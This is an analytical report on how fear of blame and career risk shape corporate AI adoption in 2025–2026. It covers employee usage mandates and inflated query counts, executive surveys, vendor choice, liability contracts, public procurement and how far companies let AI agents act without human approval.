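In 2023, Samsung employees risked dismissal for using AI tools. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees that he now expected everyone to use AI. Performance reviews would cover AI use, and teams that wanted to hire would first have to show why AI could not do the work. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in an August 2025 podcast that he had given his engineers about a week to start using AI coding tools, then dismissed some who had not done so and had no good excuse.

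Refusing such an order is now a career risk for an employee, as it was for the insurer's manager whose board demanded AI. But Lütke and Armstrong were talking about using tools their companies had already approved, so their orders don't show that a manager would lose a job for declining to buy an AI agent. Both also run technology companies, where an engineer can check AI-written code before anyone relies on it.

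Some employers set numerical targets. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines a large medical-device company in China that opened an AI assistant to its office, sales and research employees in March 2025. The assistant could search the company's technical documents and customer records. With it, a salesperson might prepare for a hospital visit in ten minutes instead of 40 to 60. Even so, only 14.8% of employees tried it in the first month.

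The chief executive's office then ordered about 5,000 people to submit at least 200 queries a month. Those who fell short would get a warning the first time and a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay after that. Another 31.2% of employees tried the assistant in April and 9.1% in May. About 45% had still never used it two months after the order.

Those who did use it aimed for 200 queries. Of these employees, 12% submitted exactly 200 and 95% submitted no more than 220. Queries surged toward the end of each month. Gong and colleagues used an AI classifier, which they checked against human judgements, to sort every query by its relevance to the employee's job. They found that 31% of queries were either exact repeats or unrelated to work. By 2026, workers in the technology industry called inflating their usage this way "tokenmaxxing," after tokens, the units of text that AI models process.

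In July, after employees complained that the target took too much time, headquarters halved it to 100 without looking at what people were asking the assistant. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and branches disagreed about whether the memo was binding. Nineteen branches adopted the lower target at once, others did so later, and 15 were still enforcing the old one in December. Some local managers had waited for written confirmation, perhaps to protect themselves, since nobody could criticise them for enforcing the last formal order, or perhaps because the memo was unclear.

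The confusion allowed Gong and colleagues to compare branches that had switched with those that had not. The lower target reduced usage by 29 queries per employee a month, or 30% of the average. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the decline, and the number of useful queries hardly changed. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

That increase seems too large to come from saved time alone. If a query takes two minutes, 29 of them take about an hour, which is less than 1% of a working month. Gong and colleagues suggest that employees also moved toward more valuable uses. The branches that acted promptly on the memo may have been improving in other ways, although sales in the two groups had followed similar trends before the change. The evidence on wasted queries is stronger because it comes directly from what employees typed.

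The company's usage count would have misled its board, because adoption was partly in name only, with some employees just making it look to their managers as if they used the tool. But the order also did some good, because it got many people to try a tool they had ignored.

### Hiding AI use from an evaluator

Employees may also use AI less when others can see them using it. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this by hiring 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, for a half-hour job that paid $10 and involved sorting images into categories. Each worker chose an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then switch. A personnel specialist would review the results, and 30% of the workers would be invited back at double the pay.

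Almog showed the specialist every worker's final accuracy and, for a randomly selected group, also how often each worker had changed an answer to match the AI. Workers knew which information the specialist would see about them. They also knew that the specialist had been told to choose the people likely to be most accurate at the same task, again with AI help, so anyone who wanted the extra work had no good reason to ignore sound advice.

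| | Specialist sees accuracy only | Specialist also sees reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answers switched to the AI's recommendation | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They followed the AI less and made more mistakes, and they did not become better at choosing when to follow it. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their strong record on Upwork made no difference.

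Almog tested what the workers were afraid of by letting them choose whether the employer's public feedback on their profiles would praise their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. When the feedback would also reveal how much they had used AI, the share choosing confidence more than doubled. They seem to have worried that following the AI would make them look unsure of themselves.

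The fear had some basis. Almog later had returning workers rate one another, made them more likely to be paired with someone they had rated highly, and paid them according to their partner's accuracy. They still gave people lower ratings for using AI. Following three more AI recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than getting one answer wrong.

The participants were freelancers doing a short task for a stranger, and none was deciding whether a company should buy anything. But the experiment is better evidence of career risk than any survey in this field, because Almog changed only who could see the behaviour and measured what people did. It also complicates the idea that employees are now under pressure to use AI. The Chinese company's employees inflated their visible use because their employer punished low numbers, while Almog's workers reduced theirs because they expected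 an evaluator to think less of them. Both groups were trying to make a good impression, and their work suffered. A company that orders its employees to use AI may therefore get little benefit if their direct managers still see using it as a sign of weakness.

### What executives say they fear

Chief executives who give such orders may be under pressure themselves. Several surveys have asked senior executives whether AI could cost them their jobs:

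| Survey | Respondents | What they agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataiku, January–February 2025 | 504 chief executives in the US, UK, France and Germany | They could lose their job within two years without measurable business gains from AI | 74% |
| Virtualization Review on Dataiku's 2025 survey | More than 800 senior data executives | Their job is at risk if AI does not deliver measurable results within two years | 60% |
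| Dataiku, December 2025–January 2026 | 600 CIOs in nine countries | Their role will be at risk if the company does not make measurable gains from AI within two years | 74% |
| Dataiku, February–March 2026 | 900 chief executives in eight countries | Their job will be at risk by the end of 2026 if AI fails | 80% |
| BCG, published January 2026 | 640 chief executives | Their job stability depends on getting AI investments and strategy right by 2026 | 50% |

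Harris Poll ran all four Dataiku surveys. The surveys of chief executives and CIOs covered only companies with revenue above about $500 million. Dataiku sells AI software and BCG sells advice on AI strategy, so both benefit if executives believe that their jobs depend on AI. This interest doesn't make the answers false, but it probably affected which questions the sponsors asked and which results they put in the headline.

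A bigger problem is that each question asks what would happen if AI went badly, and a chief executive can lose the job over almost any large failure. Without the same question about a failed merger or a bad year for sales, nobody can tell whether AI is an unusual threat. The answers show that executives feel accountable for AI, but not whether they feel safer buying it or waiting, since either can leave them without measurable gains. *The vast majority of CEOs are fearful of losing their jobs* (Mollman, 2025) reports Dataiku's chief executive, Douetteau, as saying that chief executives feared being called irresponsible if they moved too fast and being replaced by a more AI-minded successor if they moved too slowly.

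Dataiku presented the rise from 74% to 80% as a sign of growing pressure on chief executives. The later survey added the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, so the two totals are not comparable. Among American chief executives, the share rose only from 79% to 81%, which could easily be chance because the first survey included just 201 of them. The share of these executives who said their boards were pressing them for measurable results from AI rose more clearly, from 61% to 72%.

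When Dataiku asked chief executives in 2026 to choose which worried them more, 65% chose investing too much in AI while the market had no clear leader, and 35% chose investing too little while they waited for winners to emerge. The share who were confident about deploying AI agents at scale had fallen from 41% to 31% in a year. These answers suit Dataiku, whose product lets customers combine several suppliers, but they contradict the idea that executives are only afraid of being late.

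BCG asked chief executives which of several statements best described how they felt about investing in AI. Britain had the largest share choosing pressure, at 26%, but 44% there chose confidence that AI would pay off. In the United States, 23% chose pressure and 52% chose confidence. Executives may prefer to describe themselves as confident, so the true share acting under pressure could be higher, but these answers do not support the claim that most are investing out of fear.

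Fear of investing too much has not yet led many executives to plan cuts. In the same BCG survey of 2,360 executives, only 6% said their company would reduce its AI investment if it failed to pay off in 2026. Some may keep investing because they believe in AI's long-term value, and others because they don't want to admit a mistake. Chief executives in Dataiku's 2025 survey suspected that 35% of AI initiatives were "AI washing," meant more for show than for results.

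### Telling companies what their competitors do

Two experiments tested whether companies change their plans when they learn what their competitors are doing. For *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) added questions to the Bank of Italy's annual survey of firms with at least 20 employees. About 3,080 firms estimated what share of similar companies used robots, AI or both. The researchers then told a random half of the firms the actual share, taken from the previous year's answers. Afterward, all the firms predicted their competitors' use in 2027 and stated their own plans.

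Firms in the group that received no information underestimated their competitors' use by an average of 24.6 percentage points, and 93% of them guessed too low by at least 2.5 points. The online form let respondents in the other group go back after seeing the right answer, and some seem to have improved their first guess. Cullen and colleagues suggest that these respondents didn't want to look ignorant. The researchers therefore measured the error only among firms that had not seen the answer.

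The information increased the share of firms planning to use robots by 2027 from 37.6% to 44.3%. It had no clear effect on plans for AI. The estimated change was 2.1 percentage points for predictive AI and −0.2 points for generative AI. These estimates were imprecise, and the data were also consistent with increases of about seven points for predictive AI and five points for generative AI.

In *Innovation without borders*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues ran a similar experiment at the end of 2025 with 3,316 firms in twelve euro-area countries, this time asking and informing them only about AI. Firms estimated how many similar companies had invested in it, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. On average, they underestimated the share by 14 percentage points for their own country and 7 points for the three large countries. The paper's summary for general readers gives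 an error of more than 20 points, but the lower figures fit the data better, since the average guess for the home country was about 16% and the average investment rate was about 28%.

Firms that received the correct figures planned to spend 10.13% of their investment on AI over the next year, compared with 8.33% among the others. For each additional percentage point in the share of domestic competitors that a firm expected to invest in AI, it planned to devote another 0.57 percentage points of its own investment to AI. Information about foreign competitors had no detectable effect.

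The researchers also estimated how much firms trusted the new information, using the formula

new belief = weight × figure received + (1 − weight) × earlier guess

Firms kept most of their original estimate even after a central bank told them the true figure. They gave the new figure for domestic competitors a weight of 0.35, so a firm that had guessed 16% and then heard that the true figure was 28% would revise its belief to 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 16, or about 20%. In Italy the weight was 0.26.

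### Why the two experiments disagree about AI

Cullen and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effect on AI in Italy. About half of the firms already planned to use AI, which left less room for an increase. Many of their competitors were also only experimenting with it, so catching up was less urgent than with robots, which firms tend to use extensively.

Differences between the two experiments may matter more. The Italian firms received one figure for robots and AI combined, while the European firms received a figure for AI alone. A furniture maker told that 60% of its competitors used "robots and/or AI" could reasonably conclude that they had bought robots.

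The two studies also measured different outcomes: whether a firm would use AI at all in the Italian survey, and how much it would spend in the European one. When Baumann and colleagues tested whether firms would spend anything on AI, they too found no statistically significant effect. In the group that received no information, 78% already planned to spend something. News about competitors therefore seems to lead companies already interested in AI to plan to spend more, but there is little evidence that it persuades the rest to start. If so, the two studies hardly conflict.

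Both recorded plans, which firms may not carry out. Some respondents may also have named a higher figure because they thought the researchers wanted one. This is less likely to explain the European result, because respondents who wanted to please the researchers should have reacted to the foreign figures as well.

The experiments show that companies respond to their competitors, but they don't show that managers fear for their careers. A firm might spend more because it doesn't want to lose customers, or because its competitors' investment suggests that AI works. Baumann and colleagues found larger effects among smaller firms and in more competitive markets, which points to the first reason, though some of these estimates are unreliable. A hired manager might also worry that the board will ask why domestic competitors are ahead. But about 80% of the European firms belonged to a family, a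 group of entrepreneurs or a single person, and more than half had fewer than 15 employees. Many of the people running them could not easily be dismissed, so career risk is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

Managers who want to match their competitors underestimate how many of them have invested in AI, and the size of the error suggests that imitation is currently slowing investment. As managers learn the real number, imitation should start to speed investment up, even if the technology doesn't improve. This may already have happened at large companies. In Dataiku's 2026 survey, 56% of chief executives believed that competitors had stronger AI strategies than their own.

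### Who is under pressure to adopt

The risk of blame now gives chief executives of large companies a reason to adopt AI that few of them had in 2023, especially in the United States, where more boards are demanding results. They may also benefit before those results arrive. Wang found that chief executives' pay rose the year after their companies invested in fashionable technology. But most chief executives in Dataiku's latest survey were more worried about investing too much than too little. They are under pressure to show results from AI, and a cautious purchase with a measurable saving can do that better than a large, risky investment.

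CIOs are in a harder position, because their chief executives want AI but also question how the CIOs buy it. In Dataiku's survey, 71% thought their AI budget was likely to be cut or frozen if they missed their targets for the first half of 2026, and 74% regretted at least one major choice of AI supplier or platform in the previous 18 months. A CIO with six months to produce results has good reason to prefer an AI agent that saves a little money immediately to one that would save far more in two years. The threat of blame encourages adoption here, but it may lead the company to choose the wrong project.

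For other employees, whether using AI is the safer choice depends on who is judging them. An engineer at Coinbase in 2025 was safer using AI, while a freelancer in Almog's experiment felt safer ignoring some of its advice. For owners of small firms, competition is probably a stronger motive than fear of blame.

Security chiefs and lawyers have much the same reasons for caution as they did in 2023, and an order from the chief executive to use more AI does not remove those reasons. A company can therefore punish employees for not using AI while its own reviewers delay the AI agents those employees have asked for.

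## 2025 to 2026: how blame affects which AI agents companies buy

Outsiders can rarely see how long those reviewers delay an AI agent, or whether the delay does any good. IBM's *Chief AI Officers See Where AI Creates Value* (2026) surveyed 1,667 executives in charge of their companies' AI, and 75% said that governance, risk or compliance delayed "AI-driven action." That could mean that a committee took three months to approve an agent, or that an agent waited an hour for someone to approve a payment. The figure also counts a two-day legal delay the same as a year-long one. IBM sells software and advice for governing AI, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

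Few sources measure how long companies take to review AI purchases. The 16 to 20 weeks typical of AI purchases in the Levelpath survey include price negotiations. IBM asked executives about a later stage, the time a successful project takes to spread through the whole company. Executives whose companies reported stronger results said eight months, and the rest said 13.5. Of the more successful executives, 96% said they stopped or cut back projects that failed to deliver, even those with a senior sponsor, compared with 46% of the others. A company that can drop a bad agent risks less by approving one, so it can shorten its review. But executives who feel successful may describe both their results and their habits too favorably.

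Many of these executives have jobs that encourage them to avoid blame. Only 18% had full control over their company's AI investment. In a separate survey of 2,000 technology executives, IBM (2026) found that two thirds of CIOs and chief technology officers were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. An executive who will be blamed for a system, but cannot decide how other departments use it, can still require more people to approve it.

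### Which departments resisted, and why

In *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) studied 51 successful AI deployments at 41 organisations, interviewing executives and project leaders between August 2025 and February 2026. Staff departments such as legal, human resources, risk and compliance were the most frequent source of resistance (35%), ahead of the employees who would use the system (23%). Lawyers worried about liability, and compliance officers about regulators. In 18% of cases, legal or compliance teams had at some point delayed a project for months or restricted it to uses of little value.

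All 51 deployments eventually worked, which limits what we can conclude from them. Pereira and colleagues report that security requirements did not stop any project in the 12 cases with complete data, but a project stopped for security reasons would not have been in the sample. They did ask about earlier failures, and 61% of the deployments came after at least one failed attempt.

One way to tell justified review from self-protection is to check whether the review changed the system, as it did at a large American retail bank. Regulators had placed the bank under formal orders after past compliance problems, and its policy prohibited any software or hardware outside its own firewall, which ruled out cloud AI models. Over several years, the bank built a filter that replaces the names, account numbers and dollar amounts in a customer's message with invented ones. The cloud model works out what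 the customer wants, and the bank restores the real details before replying.

That work makes customers safer, and the bank can reuse the filter for later projects. Some of the delay may still have been avoidable. Pereira and colleagues note that the bank might now get similar results by running an open-source model on its own machines, without changing its policy. People in the same department can also do sound engineering and still be afraid. An executive at a large bank told them that he had spent almost all his time on risk and controls, "where everyone is very afraid to do anything."

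The study's best evidence of self-protection comes from companies that changed the incentives of their legal and human resources departments. These departments found ways to let projects through once AI adoption affected their pay and they no longer had to take the blame for a failure. If they had objected only to flaws in the software, relief from blame should have made no difference. But these companies changed pay and blame together, and some also gave the reviewers a role in governing AI, so nobody can say which change persuaded them. A lawyer whose bonus depends on AI adoption may also overlook real dangers, so judging the new arrangement would require counting the errors and lawsuits that followed.

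Pereira and colleagues found no case in which a company punished anyone for a failed AI project. Wherever they could trace the executive who sponsored the failed attempt, that person also led the successful one. Most teams (73%) deliberately started small, which the researchers call a political calculation because "cheap failures do not end careers." But small pilots are also good engineering, and a study of successes may miss companies that punish failure. The findings fit the theory of career risk, but they do not measure how much difference punishment makes.

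Slow review can also increase the risks it is meant to reduce. Some hospitals took so long to evaluate transcription software for consultations that exhausted doctors started using it without permission. This left patients' records less protected than they would have been after a quicker, imperfect review.

### Approvers who fear for their role

Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang, professors at Harvard Business School, explain resistance differently. They argue that managers turn down some AI systems that would improve the organisation's performance because approving them would weaken the managers' own authority or standing. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Manager's AI Dilemma* summarises their account of these "self-disruptive technologies."

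Such a technology can threaten a manager in three ways. *Role compression* leaves the manager monitoring decisions instead of making them. *Control shift* moves decisions to an algorithm or a central analytics team. *Span erosion* reduces the people, budgets or processes that a manager influences, even if the title stays the same. In a hypothetical case, a procurement manager might delay a tool that demonstrably cuts costs because it would centralise the decisions that made the manager important. Narayandas described similar resistance in HCAMag's *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over*, saying that salespeople had refused to enter data into the first sales software for fear of exposing how they really won deals.

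Managers who fear blame and managers who fear for their roles can react to the same news in opposite ways. Suppose a vendor cuts the error rate of its insurance claims agent from 5% to 1%. A manager who fears blame should become more willing to approve the agent, while one whose standing rests on judging difficult claims has more reason to refuse it, because her employer would need her less. Learning that ten competitors have bought the agent would reassure the first manager and might alarm the second. Companies could test which fear is behind managers' reluctance by checking whether resistance falls or rises as products improve.

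The Stanford cases give the role explanation some support. IT departments mostly helped AI projects, although technology chiefs expect to take much of the blame when AI fails. AI tends to enlarge an IT department's role, because other departments come to depend on its platforms and data. Lawyers and compliance officers likewise became more supportive once they had a part in governing AI. But frontline workers' fear of replacement appeared in only two cases, so a threat to one's job does not always produce visible resistance. People may also be less willing to admit that they fear being replaced than that they have legal concerns.

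Narayandas and Zhang recommend redesigning the approving manager's role along with the technology. The company would give the manager higher-level judgements to make and the right to override the system, present the system as an aid, commit to moving people into new work, and have a senior executive take over some of the accountability. Doing all of this together may be sensible, but it would be a poor test of their theory. A senior executive who accepts accountability also removes the fear of blame, so if the redesign succeeded, either their theory or the fear of blame could explain it.

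Resistance may not decide the outcome, either. Joshua Gans's model in *Internal Disagreement and Disruptive Technologies* starts from the observation that when some people resent a change, others often resent its absence. If the insurer refuses the agent, its head of claims may leave or stop cooperating with the departments that blocked her. The firm then faces harm whichever way it decides. If the supporters can do more damage than the opponents, internal conflict makes adoption more likely, an effect that surveys covering only resistance will miss.

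### Do companies crowd into the same vendor?

Blame avoidance should lead managers to favour the best-known vendor. Two investment firms have surveyed large buyers of AI models, and each found that a company it had invested in led the market. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, polled 100 executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that 78% of these companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's. OpenAI received about 56% of spending on models. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, measured usage in production instead of spending and put Anthropic first in mid-2025 with 32%, followed by OpenAI with 25% and Google with 20%.

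Three American companies dominated in the surveys. They supplied 77% of usage in Menlo's figures, and executives surveyed by Andreessen Horowitz expected them to take 89% of spending in 2026. But few companies can afford to train a leading model, so a small number of vendors would dominate even if no buyer feared blame.

Changes in the leader's share are better evidence. IBM's private mainframe customers rarely left it in the 1970s, but in Menlo's figures OpenAI's share fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% less than two years later. If executives had only wanted the vendor least likely to get them blamed, they would have had little reason to leave so quickly. Willison (2024) quotes an earlier Menlo report on why companies changed models, in which 46% cited security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% new capabilities. Security is easy to defend to a board, but its lead over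 the other reasons was too small to suggest that fear of blame outweighed value.

Some signs of caution remain. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* describes OpenAI as the default vendor for large deployments, and attributes its lead to brand trust, an early start and connections to software that companies already use. Of these, only brand trust might reflect a wish to avoid blame, but customers can also trust a brand because it has served them well.

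Conformity should be easiest to detect where any good model would work, because buyers lose nothing by choosing a cheaper one. In the Stanford study, models were fully interchangeable in 42% of deployments, and in 71% of those that handled routine tasks such as sorting support requests. Pereira and colleagues cite research showing that open models reached about 90% of proprietary models' performance at roughly a sixth of the price per token. Yet the companies they studied overwhelmingly chose proprietary models, and more than two thirds of those that discussed their reasons cited capability rather than cost.

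The price of a model can be a small part of a project's cost, so this choice may be less distorted than it looks. Suppose a company pays $60,000 a year for the proprietary model behind an agent. An open model at a sixth of the price would save $50,000 a year, which probably would not pay for the engineer needed to run it. With 100 times as much traffic, switching would save $5 million. Even a manager with no fear of blame would therefore have good reason to stay with the familiar vendor at low volumes and reconsider at high ones.

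Most of the organisations in the Stanford study used several models, and the most sophisticated had built software to switch between them. One technology company sent each customer question to whichever model offered the best balance of cost, speed and accuracy. Being able to switch protects the firm if a vendor declines, and it spares the manager from having to defend a single choice of vendor. Other buyers don't choose a model at all. Menlo Ventures (2025) found that more than half of companies' AI spending that year went to finished applications, whose makers usually pick the model.

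### The companies that chose Chinese models

Some American companies use Chinese open-weight models, a choice that is much harder to defend politically. Anyone can download these models, adapt them and run them on their own machines. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China concluded that businesses chose them because they were inexpensive, customisable and competitive with leading American systems (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

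The report examined three companies. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

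The best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a comparison that the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A firm that wanted to adapt and run its own model therefore had a good business reason to choose a Chinese one, which a simple theory of conformity would not predict.

But these are unusual buyers. All three are technology companies with engineers who can test and host a model themselves, and Airbnb has enough traffic for a low price per request to matter. Founders also had influence at all three. Airbnb and DoorDash each had a co-founder as chief executive, and Anysphere was founded only in 2022. A founder is hard to dismiss and so can protect an engineer who makes an unusual choice, but three hand-picked companies are not enough to separate the effect of that protection from the effect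 of technical skill.

Companies could also adopt open-weight models without an ordinary purchase. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Without a vendor, there is no price to negotiate or contract to sign, so several members of the usual buying committee have nothing to veto. Companies do sometimes review open-weight models, as DoorDash did when it authorised its models internally. Anysphere's customers bought Cursor under its own brand, and the origin of its model became public only after an outside developer identified it.

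The chairmen say that Chinese models have spread from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies. A July letter in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) likewise described users ranging from large technology firms to start-ups. According to Bot Mutiny, Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models, but hobbyists and researchers also download models, and companies may not deploy the ones they download. In Menlo's mid-2025 figures, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had only 1% of corporate usage. Use has probably grown since, but Pereira and colleagues found in early 2026 that most American companies still relied on American providers, partly for compliance and support.

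Choosing a Chinese model also carried a personal risk for employees. In April, the committees wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere to ask how they had chosen their models (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). They also asked the employees involved to attend a briefing, a request that an engineer who had picked an OpenAI model would not have faced.

A cautious manager might also have sound reasons to avoid these models. The report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Running a model on American servers reduces the risk of sending data to China but doesn't fix flaws in the model. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) quotes cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery, who expects companies to ignore security "as always" for a lower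 initial price. If he is right, more fear of blame would improve this particular decision.

### Who pays when an agent is wrong

A company that downloads a free model usually has no vendor to share the cost of a failure. Companies that buy from a vendor can negotiate how that cost is shared, and some value the protection highly. Several companies in the Stanford study addressed worries about data control by relying on contracts with cloud providers instead of running models themselves. A cloud software company rejected most open or free tools because of their privacy and security terms.

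These contracts divide losses between the vendor and the buyer, but they do not usually release the buyer from its duties to customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told him.

Suppose a retailer pays $300,000 a year for an agent that handles refunds, and the agent wrongly pays out $1 million that the retailer cannot recover from its customers. The retailer's protection depends on the arrangement:

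| Arrangement | Who bears the $1 million loss | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's promise to cover copyright claims | The retailer | Avoiding copied material |
| Vendor's liability limited to one year's fees | The retailer pays at least $700,000; the vendor pays up to $300,000 if it broke the contract | Reliability, but weakly |
| Business insurance that excludes AI | The retailer | Caution by the buyer |
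| Special AI insurance | The AI insurer, within the policy's terms and limit | Reliability, if the insurer tests for it |
| Certificate of good AI management | The retailer | Sound procedures, or the paperwork for them |

Vendors' promises to cover legal claims, known as indemnities, date mostly from 2023. That September, Microsoft promised to defend business customers of its Copilot tools against copyright suits over the tools' output, and to pay any resulting judgments, as long as customers used the built-in filters. Google and OpenAI soon made similar promises. The vendor bears a loss that it can reduce, for example through better filters, and the customer has a reason to leave the filters on. These indemnities don't help a retailer whose agent sends money to the wrong people, because they cover only copyright claims.

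The limit on liability matters more for an agent's ordinary mistakes. Software contracts commonly cap what the vendor owes at about a year's fees and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. The cap is useful because no vendor could offer a $300,000 product if one customer's mistake might bankrupt it. But it also weakens the vendor's reason to prevent errors. Suppose $50,000 of extra testing would reduce the chance of a $1 million error from 10% to 2%. The testing saves an expected 0.08 × $1 million = $80,000, so it is worth doing. With a $300,000 cap, the vendor saves only 0.08 × $300,000 = $24,000 and has no contractual reason to pay for it. Unless the vendor also fears losing customers, the testing is worth paying for only if the cap exceeds $625,000.

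The manager who signed the contract also has her own job to protect. Negotiating a higher cap on the vendor's liability shows the board that she was careful, even if the product stays the same, and so does getting an indemnity from a famous company. Either may be a good bargain for the firm, but neither guarantees that she will keep her job after the agent has lost $1 million.

Insurers have begun to separate AI from other risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, for use from January 2026. These policies mainly cover injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, so they would seldom have paid for the mistaken refunds anyway. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an exclusion more relevant to career risk, since the policies it applies to include the insurance that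 protects directors and executives against claims over their decisions. An executive whose policy contains it could face legal costs that the insurer would otherwise have paid, unless the company covers them. This gives the executive a personal reason to be cautious even if the AI agent is a good investment.

New insurance policies may do more for reliability. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover for AI failures through insurers at Lloyd's of London. It first assesses how well a system performs, and the policy can pay if performance later falls well below that level. An insurer that loses money on unreliable systems has a strong reason to test them, and can charge less for better ones. But this cover depends on performance getting worse. If a chatbot goes from getting 95% of its answers right to 85%, the buyer may have a claim, but not if it got 85% right from the start.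 The buyer still has to decide whether the original error rate is acceptable.

The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is the one furthest removed from an agent's performance. The international standard behind it, published in December 2023, specifies how an organisation should manage AI, including assigning responsibility, assessing risks, monitoring systems and correcting problems. An outside auditor checks whether the organisation does these things. The standard sets no maximum error rate for an agent, and certification does not increase what a vendor owes after a mistake.

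The certificate still has some value, because a vendor that has to record failures and fix their causes should have fewer of them over time. But like an audit report on a cloud provider, it is weak evidence of how the product will behave in the buyer's own business. A retailer that wanted reliability could ask for the agent's error rate on last year's refunds, and make part of the vendor's fee depend on matching it. Reviewers would then have a result to examine, which would also shorten the argument over explanations that has delayed many projects in Dataiku's survey.

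### Public buyers and the cost of an unusual choice

Public officials have less freedom to make such bargains, and competitors can formally challenge their choices. In the United States, a company that loses a bid for a federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which normally has 100 days to decide. If the company files soon enough after the award, the agency must usually suspend work until GAO decides. By GAO's count, 52% of protesters in the 2024 fiscal year obtained some form of relief, either because GAO upheld their complaint or because the agency changed course first. Auditors may also examine the purchase years later, when the official can no longer explain why it seemed reasonable at the time.

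These rules protect taxpayers against favouritism, and losing bidders can challenge a popular choice as well as an unusual one. But an unfamiliar vendor may need a longer justification, which gives a rival more to attack. Suppose an AI agent would save a government agency $10,000 a day. A 100-day suspension would then cost $1 million. If choosing a little-known vendor raises the chance of a suspension from 10% to 30%, the expected cost rises by $200,000. Even an official with no fear for her career should require the little-known agent to be worth $200,000 more, and any reluctance beyond that would be evidence of blame avoidance.

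The government has meanwhile made it very easy for agencies to choose a well-known AI product. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for federal agencies, arranged for them to buy OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude for $1 per agency for a year. Officials don't need competing quotations for a purchase that small, so they could start using either product without a competition that anyone might protest. This probably sped up adoption, but it also meant that an agency could come to depend on a product before comparing it with others at the normal price, as had happened with Microsoft's GCC High. Officials who want a small vendor's product still have to run a competition and defend the result, because small vendors cannot give their software away.

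The House chairmen's report recommends a stronger barrier to one unusual choice, the use of Chinese models. It proposes barring them from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for exceptions, and listing the models inside each product so that buyers can trace them. The list would help careful buyers, since Cursor's customers could not have assessed the risks of a model they did not know they were using. The ban would replace the buyer's judgement with a rule and would also affect private companies that sell to the government. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, although it could abandon most of its others almost immediately. An official who thought a Chinese model was best for a harmless task could still apply for an exception, but would have to sign the application.

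## 2025 to 2026: how cautiously companies let unreliable agents act

A company that has bought an AI agent still has to decide what the agent may do without human approval. The insurer in the earlier example could let its claims agent recommend decisions, pay claims under $500 by itself, or pay all claims by itself. Managers can reduce their own risk by limiting the agent's permissions instead of cancelling the project, so fear of blame may affect those permissions more than when the company buys the agent. But an agent that makes mistakes should have limited permissions even if no manager fears blame.

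### How much agents do on their own

The most detailed evidence comes from the engineers who build agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. It focuses on the 86 survey respondents whose systems were in production or in pilots. Of the 60 who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person has to step in, 68% said ten at most and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who described how they check results, 74% relied on people, 52% had another AI model judge the output, and 42% used fixed rules. These samples are small, with margins of error of about 12 points for the 68% and 15 points for the 74%, and many respondents probably came from the researchers' own professional networks.

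The interviewed teams also restricted their agents in other ways. In 16 of the 20 cases, the agent followed a sequence of tasks people had set in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It works out how to do each task but cannot change the order. Another agent investigates faults in live computer systems but cannot change those systems, so it writes bug reports for engineers to act on. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that team used an isolated environment where automated tests checked the agent's work before release.

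Limits like these make sense even if nobody fears losing their job. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes five steps without error 90% of the time, ten steps 82% of the time and fifty steps only 36% of the time. A person who steps in early can correct a mistake before the agent builds on it. The engineers' priorities fit this explanation, since 38% put technical performance (which includes reliability) first, while 17% put compliance first and 3% governance. But engineers seldom give the final approval, so their answers may understate how much their managers worry about blame.

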